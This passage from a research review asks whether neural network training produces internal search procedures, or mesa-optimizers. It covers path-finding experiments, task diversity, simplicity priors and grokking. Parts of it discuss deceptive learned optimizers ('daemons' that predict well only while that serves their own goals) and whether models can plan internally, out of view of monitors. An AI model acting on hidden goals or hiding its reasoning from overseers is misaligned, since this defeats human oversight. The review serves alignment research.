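Xu and colleagues then took models that had learned five steps and tested them on deeper graphs without further training. The best still beat chance at eight steps (one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o), but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. A model could therefore carry out the procedure at depths where direct training had failed to produce it.

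On graphs deeper than those they were trained on, the models often failed by naming a vertex that was on the right branch but too far from the centre. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently traced the path back from the target and run out of steps before reaching the correct vertex.

Writing out the steps removed almost all of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write the path back from the target, the models needed only about 20 training updates and solved twenty-step graphs nearly perfectly. Training rewards each written vertex separately, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed task.

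Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out the path, then removed the written vertices one by one during training so that it had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it eventually did six steps without writing any of them. The same design had failed to learn four steps from final answers alone, which is strong evidence that the obstacle there was discovering the procedure. But with three or more branches it got no further than three steps, so its ability to carry out the procedure was also limited.

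The distinction helps reconcile two earlier results. Bachmann and Nagarajan found total failure, but they did not test very short branches. Their graphs with a length setting of five have four vertices per branch, one more than a small transformer can learn at a single depth. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers could search much further ahead, but their balanced training data mixed many depths. Xu and colleagues argue that the shallow graphs let the networks learn the procedure gradually. In the rough model above, learning a single lookup is enough to improve predictions on graphs that need only one. Once that lookup is reliable, learning the next one improves predictions on slightly longer graphs. Gradient descent lacks this gradual route when every graph is equally deep.

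This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways, including the types of graph and the amount of data (100,000 graphs versus hundreds of millions). Training the same network with and without shallow graphs would be a cleaner test.

The results weaken the 2019 argument's appeal to capacity, because on a task that rewards only the complete procedure, making the network larger hardly helped training reach it. But they don't show that search is unlikely to emerge in general. Large training sets usually contain problems of many difficulties, and a model that learns from the easy ones may never face the all-or-nothing situation that Xu and colleagues constructed. The generalization from five steps to eight mildly supports the claim that such procedures carry over to new situations, though only for a few extra steps.

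Xu and colleagues also conclude that if models cannot discover long plans internally, they have to write them out, where people can monitor them. This is reasonable for models that learn only from final answers on hard problems, but less reassuring for models that could learn a procedure another way, such as from easier problems or by gradually dropping written steps.

### Changes that make the task learnable

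Frydenlund disputes that the failures reveal a basic flaw in next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models. Several small changes made the task learnable. Frydenlund was responding to Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper, since "The Depth Ceiling" came out later, but the objection is relevant to both.

One change was to hide or replace some of the path vertices during training. The network then sometimes has to predict a vertex two or three edges away from the nearest one it can rely on, which is a shorter version of the full task. Another was to train the network to rank all the remaining path vertices at each step, so that the first prediction also carries information about the later ones. Frydenlund argues that such changes break the problem into parts that the network can learn separately. This agrees well with the account Xu and colleagues give, because in both, training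 succeeds when something rewards the intermediate steps.

Frydenlund also found that the standard method could work if the edges of each branch appeared in order from the centre outwards. In this kind of transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the edges are shuffled, the network has to learn different routines depending on which of two connected edges comes first. Xu and colleagues shuffled their edges, so the input format may explain part of the difficulty they measured and part of the ceiling of three or five steps.

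Hiding vertices worked less well as the branches became longer or more numerous, and Frydenlund describes similar problems with scale across the methods. The task is learnable, but none of these methods made long searches easy to discover.

### What newer models can do without written steps

Other experiments measure how many facts a model can chain together before it answers. To answer a two-hop question such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

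Early results were poor. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports clear progress on questions about real facts. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% and 18% correctly, and 60% and 34% when the prompt ended with filler, a count from 1 to 300 that contains no intermediate results. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer returned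 with visible reasoning as wrong, and put the chance that the scores are still much too high at a bit under 10%.

A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to recall a fact, so these scores understate how many steps it can chain. In another test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, which makes the task quite similar to following edges in a graph. When the prompt also repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of four-hop questions.

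*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports much weaker results from models trained under controlled conditions. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general data, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The other designs tested at this size did no better than guessing.

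These tests measure what a model can do after training on a broad mixture of data, so they do not isolate discovery at a single depth. They show that newer generations of models can take more steps without writing them down. GPT-4o could trace four steps on star-shaped graphs from instructions alone, and GPT-5.4 managed five, or probably six. This growth is slow compared with that of the models' general abilities, but it makes any particular number of steps a poor estimate of a permanent limit.

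## How task diversity shifts the balance towards general procedures

Xu and colleagues gave their networks graphs of a single depth, and a mixture of depths might have made the procedure much easier to find. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument relies on variety for a different reason. Training has to divide its tuning among all the situations it covers. They express this in a formula that affects how to interpret experiments that vary the amount of training.

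### Dividing a budget between tuning and search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. These bits can come from training, which tunes the network in advance, or from the network itself, which searches when it meets a particular situation. The formula has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances in the environment, such as different mazes, each of which needs a completely different policy.
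- P is the number of bits that training can supply in total.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network adds in each instance by its own search.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to build a network that can do this much searching.

After paying for the search procedure, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. It has to spread them over all N instances, because tuning for one maze is no help in another. The search procedure only ever works on the maze in front of it, so it contributes its full x bits every time. Each instance therefore receives

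(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" does not specify f(x), the number of bits of optimization needed to train a system to do x bits of search. Suppose that f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search takes more training than the last, and that the training budget P is 10,000 bits. One more bit of search adds one bit to each of the N instances but leaves about 2x fewer bits for tuning, or 2x/N fewer per instance. The gain and loss balance when 2x = N, so the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, which uses the whole budget.

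| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits spent on building search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, tuning supplies nearly all of the optimization. With 200, the whole budget goes into search, and each instance gets twice as much optimization as it would from tuning alone.

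### What extra training buys

The best x in this example, N/2, does not depend on P. Once P is large enough to cover that much search, all further training goes into heuristics. With 100 instances, raising P from 10,000 to 40,000 leaves x at 50 and increases the tuning per instance from 75 bits to 375. The formula is therefore consistent with a network relying more and more on heuristics as it trains for longer on the same tasks.

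The opposite happens when the environment is too diverse for the budget. With 1,000 instances, the same increase in P doubles x from 100 to 200, and tuning still gets nothing. Only when P passes 250,000 does extra training start to go into heuristics. This partly reconciles the 2019 paper, which expected heavy training to produce heuristics, with Hubinger's later view that more training favours search. Either can be right, depending on how diverse the environment is compared with the amount of training. (Hubinger's own reason in 2021 was simplicity, which the formula leaves out.)

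Network size does not appear in the formula. It could affect f, if training finds search procedures more easily in larger networks. It could also affect the upper limit on x that Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote, because a network has limited computing power when it runs. So when Saparov and colleagues widened their networks and saw no benefit, they were testing a claim about f, not the claim about diversity.

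This flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody knows how to measure N, P or f for a real training run, so almost any single result fits some choice of values. The formula is useful mainly for predicting the direction of an effect, and its clearest prediction is that more task diversity should shift the balance towards search.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The formula assumes that each instance needs its own policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. The relevant count is the number of different policies needed, which may be far smaller than the number of inputs. A million mazes count as roughly one instance if heading towards the exit solves them all. Likewise, Saparov and colleagues' randomly connected graphs differed in almost every detail, but the same shortcut worked for most goals one or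 two steps away. Their balanced graphs had a much larger effective N with the same number of training examples.

The instances must also share rules, even though they need different answers, so that a single search procedure can work in all of them. Different mazes share rules in this way, as do different chess positions. Random noise has no such rules, and Hubinger and colleagues don't expect a network trained on it to benefit from a compressed policy.

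The formula also treats the cost of building a search procedure as independent of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever it is applied, though they accept that the cost will vary somewhat. But good search procedures often exploit the structure of their problem. Finding the longest path is easy in a graph without loops and extremely hard in graphs in general, so a procedure built only for graphs without loops can be much simpler. In Saparov and colleagues' path-finding experiments, fewer networks learned to search as the graphs got larger, which also suggests that the cost depends heavily on the environment.

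The prediction weakens if the optimization needed to produce search rises with diversity. If f(x) is Nx²/100 instead of x², it grows in proportion to the number of instances, and the best x is 50 for every N that the budget allows. More diversity then no longer produces more search, although search still makes up a growing share of the total because each instance receives less tuning.

Another problem is that f(x) = x² makes a small amount of search very easy to learn, whereas on star-shaped graphs part of a search procedure was almost useless. It would be more realistic to add a constant c to f(x) for the optimization needed before any search works. Learning to search then helps overall only if N is greater than 2√c. If c is 2,500, training should build no search procedure below 100 instances, and just above that it should jump straight to about 50 bits of search. So a gradual increase in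 diversity could produce a sudden change in the kind of algorithm a network learns.

### Memorizing tasks and learning new ones

Several experiments have varied the number of training tasks to study in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. A network can do this by recognizing a task it has seen in training, or by using a general learning procedure that also works on tasks it has never seen.

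Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random transformation and randomly reassigned the labels, so an image of a seven might be labelled "3". They trained a transformer to label an image after a sequence of labelled images from the same task. They then tested it on new scramblings and on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

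With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them. It labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from its training set, which suggests that it used the examples to identify which known task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones. After 99 examples, a transformer trained only on scrambled digits correctly labelled 74% of digits and 62% of clothing pictures in tasks it had never seen. Ordinary gradient descent, applied to each example in turn, reached 70% and 51%.

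The change was abrupt in individual networks. When Kirsch and colleagues trained small transformers on around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended in memorization and others in general learning, and almost none fell in between. One would expect this pattern if a general procedure requires a lot of learning up front, although other explanations could also produce it.

More tasks did not always help. In one setting with 65,536 tasks, the error barely moved for about 35,000 training steps, then dropped sharply. Adding tasks made this plateau longer, so some networks were still stuck when training stopped at 50,000 steps. In the 2019 formula's terms, the general procedure took more training to reach as N grew, contrary to the assumption about f. Larger batches, in which more tasks contribute to each training step, shortened the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues also removed it by using the same labels for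 a fixed share of each batch. This gave the network something easy to memorize first, and general learning followed.

The longer plateaus fit Frydenlund's result on star-shaped graphs, where a constant supply of new examples prevented the model from memorizing them but did not make the procedure easier to learn.

### A threshold in the number of regression tasks

It is hard to say exactly what a perfect memorizer would answer in the digit experiments. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, where this can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs x and an output y, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus noise. The network has to predict y for a new x from these examples.

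Training used a fixed set of tasks, from a handful up to about a million, but always with fresh inputs. The best possible strategy for the training tasks is to memorize them all and average them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples so far. If there were only two tasks, with total squared errors of 0.5 and 2.5, this memorizing strategy would give the first about 98% of the weight at the noise level in this experiment. The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates w from the examples alone and is the best possible strategy for new tasks.

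With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks increased, it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues also kept the number of tasks the same and trained on more data. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data made the transformer more like the memorizer. Above the threshold, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. To test whether the transformer had simply blurred its list of tasks because it could not store them all precisely, they compared it to a memorizing strategy with the best possible amount of blurring. The transformer still did better on new tasks.

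The threshold was also surprisingly low. It only doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. The transformer switched to the general strategy with far fewer tasks than it would take to cover that space.

This is good evidence for the direction of the diversity claim, but less good evidence for the formula. Under the formula, more training can favour heuristics at low diversity and search at high diversity, but the diversity threshold between them should rise with the amount of training. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they doubled the training data, and a smaller transformer's threshold did not change when they trained it four times as long.

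### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an explanation for why the number of tasks has this effect. They trained transformers on three kinds of task, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. The first was regression like that of Raventós and colleagues. In the second, the network saw coloured balls drawn from one of several urns and had to predict the next colour. The memorizing strategy is to work out which known urn the balls come from, and the general one is to count the colours seen so far. The third was classification, where the network could either remember each item's label or look for the item among the examples it had just seen.

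Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies. The weight depends on a quantity η, which is positive when memorizing is ahead:

η = γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here T is the number of training steps (written N in the paper), ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's error is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex the memorizer is. The constants α and γ describe how fast training turns a better fit into a preference, and β sets how strongly complexity counts within ΔK. At η = 0 the two strategies have equal weight, and at η = 2 memorizing has about 88% of the weight.

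Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler general strategy has more weight. As the term grows, memorizing can outweigh the general strategy because it fits the training tasks better. More tasks delay this, since the memorizer has to store all of them and its advantage in fit shrinks. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training needed before the two strategies have equal weight.

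To estimate each strategy's complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote it as a computer program and measured the size of the program and its data after compressing them with a file compressor. They fitted only the three constants, using the transformers' predictions at some training lengths and numbers of tasks. The formula predicted the transformers' behaviour very well, including in conditions not used for fitting. It explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions in regression, and its predictions in the urn task had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with theirs.

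On this account, longer training moves a network away from the simple strategy. This counts against the idea that more training makes gradient descent more likely to find the simplest model, at least when training repeats a fixed set of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their transformers drifted slowly towards memorizing, which conflicts with the task-diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues described. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a network above the supposed threshold just hasn't trained long enough to memorize. But their main demonstration uses the urn task, and Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift in small transformers trained on regression for two million steps. The practical difference may be small, because the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, and it could become infinite once memorizing and generalizing give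 nearly the same answers.

A greater limitation for the mesa-optimization argument is that only two strategies mattered in these tasks. A maze or a board game allows many partial heuristics of intermediate complexity, and a network might settle on one. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the size of a compressed program is a crude guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

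### What a larger network did

Network size had different effects in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Tasks needed for the general strategy | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | At least 8,192 | General learning appeared only in large enough networks |
| Raventós and colleagues, small transformer | Between 2,048 and 4,096 | More layers or more width raised the threshold |
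| Raventós and colleagues, base transformer | Between 16,384 and 32,768 | More width made no difference |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | More tasks for longer training | More width led to more memorizing |

Kirsch and colleagues compared their transformers with simple classifiers that saw only one image at a time. The number of tasks a classifier could fit grew roughly in proportion to its size, but even large classifiers never learned to handle new tasks. Large transformers departed from this proportion and could fit an apparently unlimited number of tasks. The amount of memory a network had for storing what it learned from the examples predicted success better than its parameter count. Different types of network with the same amount of memory did about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

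In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the small transformer needed fewer tasks than the base transformer to learn the general strategy. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training, also lowered that number but reduced accuracy somewhat. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the penalty on complexity, β, fell exponentially as they widened their networks.

These results fit together if size has both effects the 2019 paper describes. A network has to be large enough to hold the general procedure, as in the experiment by Kirsch and colleagues. Beyond that point, extra size reduces the pressure to compress, so the network needs more tasks before it learns the general procedure instead of memorizing. Increasing network size on a fixed set of tasks can therefore make general procedures less common. This may have happened on Roy and Saparov's separate chains, but not on Saparov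 and colleagues' balanced graphs, where memorizing was impossible.

### Whether a general procedure is a search

The three experiments support the claim that diversity favours general procedures, but give much less support to the claim that it favours search. Counting coloured balls involves no search, and ridge regression calculates its answer directly. In the regression task, the memorizing strategy looks more like search than ridge regression does, because it goes through a list of candidates and scores each one. Diversity will lead to search only where search is the best general procedure available. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely in games such as chess and Go, which branch into a huge number of positions.

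Some researchers argue that in-context learning is itself a kind of optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that when a transformer learns to predict the next token, it acquires a procedure that builds a temporary model of the current sequence and improves it by gradient descent within the forward pass. Regression shows how attention could do this. Start with the guess that w is zero and take one gradient step to reduce the squared error on the examples. The new prediction for an input x is then

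s · (y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …)

where s is the step size and xᵢ·x measures how similar each example's input is to the new one. A simplified form of attention does exactly this calculation, as it compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up their outputs in proportion to the similarity. With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 and a step size of 1, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct for w = (2, 3). Further layers can take further steps.

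*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes the evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised learning tasks in this way as "overwhelming", but adds that researchers have hardly investigated more complex tasks. Others are more doubtful, and the forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* rejects the case that two papers make on the subject, including one by von Oswald and colleagues.

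Even if transformers do work this way, it is unclear whether the result supports the 2019 argument. In the forum thread *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the commenter nostalgebraist objects that it is "vacuous" to call something an optimizer if it can't adapt to a different objective. One could describe any program as optimizing whatever function is highest when the program does what it does. The calculation above reduces squared error because of how its terms are arranged. It contains no separate statement of the objective that one could replace to make the same procedure optimize something else.

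The objection is strong against the second half of the 2019 definition, which requires an objective represented inside the system. It is weaker against the first half, since Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count learning algorithms as optimizers and do not require an optimizer to be an agent. But the safety concern is about systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. A network that adjusts a temporary model to fit the examples in its prompt chooses between predictions and improves only their accuracy.

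## Short programs, limited computing time and the simplicity argument

Task diversity pushes training towards general procedures. Hubinger and colleagues also argued from simplicity, and that argument could apply even to a single task. How likely it makes search depends on which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours and on how much computing the search needs at run time.

### The compression argument

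The argument has four steps:

1. Good performance on some tasks requires a complex policy, one that takes a lot of information to write out in full.
2. Among solutions that perform equally well, training favours the simpler ones.
3. A search procedure is a short way to specify a complex policy, because it works out each action when the situation arises.
4. On such tasks, training therefore favours search.

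"Simple" here means having a short description. The description length of an object x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

Suppose the route through each maze has 100 left-or-right junctions. Storing one route takes 100 bits, so storing the routes for n mazes takes 100n bits, ignoring the bits needed to tell the mazes apart. If a general maze solver takes 5,000 bits, it is shorter than the stored routes once there are more than 50 mazes. It is also shorter than the stored route for a single maze with more than 5,000 junctions. This is why Hubinger and colleagues think that training on one long maze could produce a program that solves all mazes, provided the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough.

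The arithmetic supports the first and third steps, at least for mazes, but the second is less certain. Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every base optimizer to favour simplicity to some extent. Developers may penalize large parameters or make parts of a network share parameters, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But none of these mechanisms directly measures the length of a program.

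### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes time:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(steps p takes) : program p outputs x }

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) raised the related concern that predictions based on description length alone can give high probability to data that would be extremely hard to compute. He proposed a measure of simplicity that takes computing time into account.

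How much this matters for search depends on how heavily each step is penalized. Suppose the maze solver visits squares one at a time and needs 4,096 steps, while looking up a stored route takes 32.

| What counts as cost | Stored routes for n mazes | General solver | Solver is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100n | 5,000 | 51 mazes |
| Levin's measure | 100n + 5 | 5,012 | 51 mazes |
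| Length plus one bit per step | 100n + 32 | 9,096 | 91 mazes |
| Length only, with a limit of 50 steps | 100n | cannot finish | never |

Levin's measure hardly changes the result, because it penalizes only the logarithm of running time, so even thousands of steps add little. A network that answers in one forward pass is closer to the last row. If it has fifty layers, it can use all of them without penalty, but it can't run a computation that needs more.

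The limit does not rule out search, because each layer can do many operations in parallel. The path-merging procedure that Saparov and colleagues found in their networks can double its range with each layer, so about 13 layers would cover a path of 4,096 steps if every merge were fully efficient. But each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters, so the network would have to store the merging step 13 times. If one copy takes 4,000 bits and the rest of the solver takes 1,000, the total is 53,000 bits, and the solver is shorter only above 530 mazes. In this example, limited serial time raises that threshold about tenfold. Networks that reuse their layers would avoid most of the extra length.

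### Whether the smallest circuit can search

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics over search. They applied the same idea to an extreme case in a conjecture about boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The conjecture, which they called speculative, is that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

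Paul Christiano had raised a version of the question in a forum post, *Open question*. He worried that a search for algorithms that had predicted well might find a "daemon", a system with its own goals that predicts well only as long as doing so serves them. If the smallest circuit never contained a daemon, penalizing size might make the search safe.

Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit probably isn't free of deception. He considers tasks such as classifying an image using labelled examples supplied with it. A circuit could store a separate solution for every possible set of examples, but it would have to grow with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit should instead contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs it. That search would find whichever model is easiest to reach,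 which need not be the smallest or fastest. If this model misbehaves on even one task, so does the smallest circuit.

This does not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that running a learning algorithm is the most efficient way to solve some set of tasks. One commenter doubted this, arguing that people use machine learning when they don't know how to write a direct solution, and that a direct solution would run faster. Hubinger replied that it is hard to imagine anything much better than gradient descent for finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would fail if the inputs were unlimited, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to do better. Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search, or anything specific to deception. Its main step merges a set of tasks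 into a single task, so the proof gives little evidence about whether small circuits search.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger adds that "penalizing time" can mean different things. A strong enough penalty on depth or running time favours a giant lookup table. A penalty on the number of gates does this less, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. He also gives an example of why fast programs may generalize badly. A program has to predict the motion of spheres bouncing around in a box, and in training the spheres collide only with near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, whereas a faster one checks only those neighbours and fails once the spheres mix.

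### Vendrov's argument from a fixed budget

Training a network doesn't select for the smallest circuit either. Developers choose the network's size and depth in advance, and gradient descent only adjusts the parameters. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that this undermines the compression argument. He imagines a network limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. In this example, training finds whichever parameters give the best approximate answers within those limits. Any computation used for search can't be used to run a better policy directly, and nothing in training favors a shorter description of the network.

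Vendrov suspects that people overestimate how natural search is because they think like programmers. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers prefer short programs, and with unlimited computing the shortest program is usually some form of search. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, but for 20 items it needs more than two quintillion shuffles on average. Nothing in gradient descent would favor such a program. Vendrov thinks it might produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead, or something people have no good intuitions for.

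Vendrov allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where heuristics work poorly and search takes little extra computing time by comparison. A preference for simplicity could then lead training to select search. Evolution may also be a misleading precedent. Humans can search, but evolution had to specify the brain through a much smaller genome, and this genomic bottleneck favours short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, noting that deep learning selects parameters directly and so has no such bottleneck. Vendrov adds that future training methods might have one, for example if many separate computers had to train a model together over slow connections.

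The exception for randomized mazes covers most of the path-finding experiments. Both sides expect search on graphs built to have no shortcuts, so a network that learns path-merging there does not show that search is favoured where good heuristics exist. Failures on these graphs do not show that Vendrov is right either. He argues that search is absent because heuristics make better use of limited computation, but the networks that failed did no better than guessing or memorizing.

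### Wentworth's reply, and two meanings of search

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth replied that this argument assumes a narrow kind of search, in which a program proposes complete solutions and rejects the bad ones. People rarely plan this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that free time is the main constraint, pick a time slot, and then choose a shop near where they will be. This eliminates most possible plans without examining them one by one.

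Wentworth argues that a general searcher can generate heuristics with a general method, so it doesn't need a separate set for every problem. One such method is relaxation, which ignores some of a problem's constraints and solves the easier version. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is an estimate of the distance left to travel. The path-finding algorithm A* can add this estimate to the distance already travelled to decide which routes to explore first. Because the heuristic depends much more on the environment than on the goal, it works for almost any start and exit in the same maze.

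He also argues that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can involve finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. Reusing one search procedure that accepts any goal is more compact than storing a separate procedure for each subproblem. So training that rewards only one final goal can still favor search that accepts many goals.

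Vendrov conceded much of this in a comment. The point about heuristics made him much more inclined to expect algorithms like A* in trained networks, despite the computation they require. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can reuse their layers. But he still rejected the compression argument.

Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By this standard, a person who solves a problem through analogies and considers only a few dozen options is doing little search. Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns something that does well on it. He sees people as good examples of search because they can work on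 many different goals.

The objection about computing time is much weaker under Wentworth's definition, because a method can count as search without enumerating many options. But the definition may be too broad. Oliver Sourbut objected that it seems to include solving a least-squares problem, such as fitting a line to data, by inverting a matrix, which follows a fixed formula and never compares options. Path-merging is closer to Wentworth's sense of search than to Vendrov's because it accepts any start and goal within its range, although path-finding is a narrow class of problem.

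The exchange therefore leaves open the possibility that networks contain efficient, goal-directed procedures that do little enumeration. Such a procedure would matter for safety because another part of the network could supply its goal. But the argument that training will produce one still depends on training favoring compact programs, which Vendrov denied.

### What gradient descent treats as simple

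Vendrov thinks the usual explanation for why large networks generalize is that training with weight decay finds solutions with a small parameter norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, so a network with parameters 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm.

A network with a small norm can still need a long description. If a network has a million parameters, each set at random to 0.001 or −0.001, its norm is only 1, but writing down the signs takes a million bits. A network with one parameter of 1,000 and the rest zero has a norm of 1,000, but can be described in a single line. These are extreme cases, but they show that a penalty on the norm could in principle favour a long program over a short one.

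Wentworth relies instead on the volume that a solution occupies in the space of possible parameter settings. If a policy needs only a few parameters to have particular values, the rest can vary freely, so many settings produce it. Suppose each parameter that matters has to fall within a particular tenth of its range. A policy with three such parameters occupies a thousandth of the space, and a policy with six occupies a millionth. Other things being equal, training that starts at a random point is more likely to end up at the policy with the larger volume.

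Vendrov objected that if many parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He said that in practice models lose a lot of performance when compressed by more than a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having even half the directions free would be a very large advantage. He added that the free directions may not line up with individual parameters, so a model with many free directions may not have as many parameters that can be deleted. Bushnaq's reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that the largest target is usually a search procedure.

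Bushnaq also suggested that the different ideas of simplicity might be roughly equivalent. His calculations suggested that good solutions occupy more volume when the network uses fewer and smaller independent features, and he guessed that a penalty on the norm would also favor such solutions. He was not sure that this amounted to Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov said his view would depend on whether the norm and description length are equivalent. That seems right, because without some such link the compression argument is about a quantity that training does not obviously reduce.

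### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Experiments on grokking test the preference for simplicity more directly. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and performs badly on new examples. Long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, it starts to answer them correctly. Researchers mostly study this with modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, which they call circuits. One memorizes the training answers and the other computes answers by a general rule. Training rewards confident correct answers, which usually require larger parameters, while weight decay penalizes large parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence with a smaller parameter norm. Grokking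 occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first, then gradually shifts to the general circuit, which lowers the total penalty.

To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, it began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing table. It never grew when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when it learned as quickly as the memorizing table.

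The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A general rule covers new examples with the same parameters, whereas memorizing another example requires more parameters or larger ones. Suppose each memorized example adds 1 to the squared norm and the general circuit always has a squared norm of 400. The general circuit then has the smaller squared norm once there are more than 400 examples. This is the same calculation as for the 50 mazes, with the squared norm in place of bits. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so it doesn't move the threshold. Varma and colleagues predict the same for real networks, though stronger weight decay may change how long grokking takes.

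Their theory also predicted that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. When Varma and colleagues continued training grokked networks on datasets well below the threshold, accuracy on new examples collapsed, which they call ungrokking. Near the threshold, networks sometimes reached only partial accuracy on new examples, 83% in one case. Ungrokking is especially relevant to the simplicity argument because the general circuit was already in place, so a failure to find it cannot explain its loss. On a small enough dataset, memorizing was apparently the simpler solution in the sense that mattered to training.

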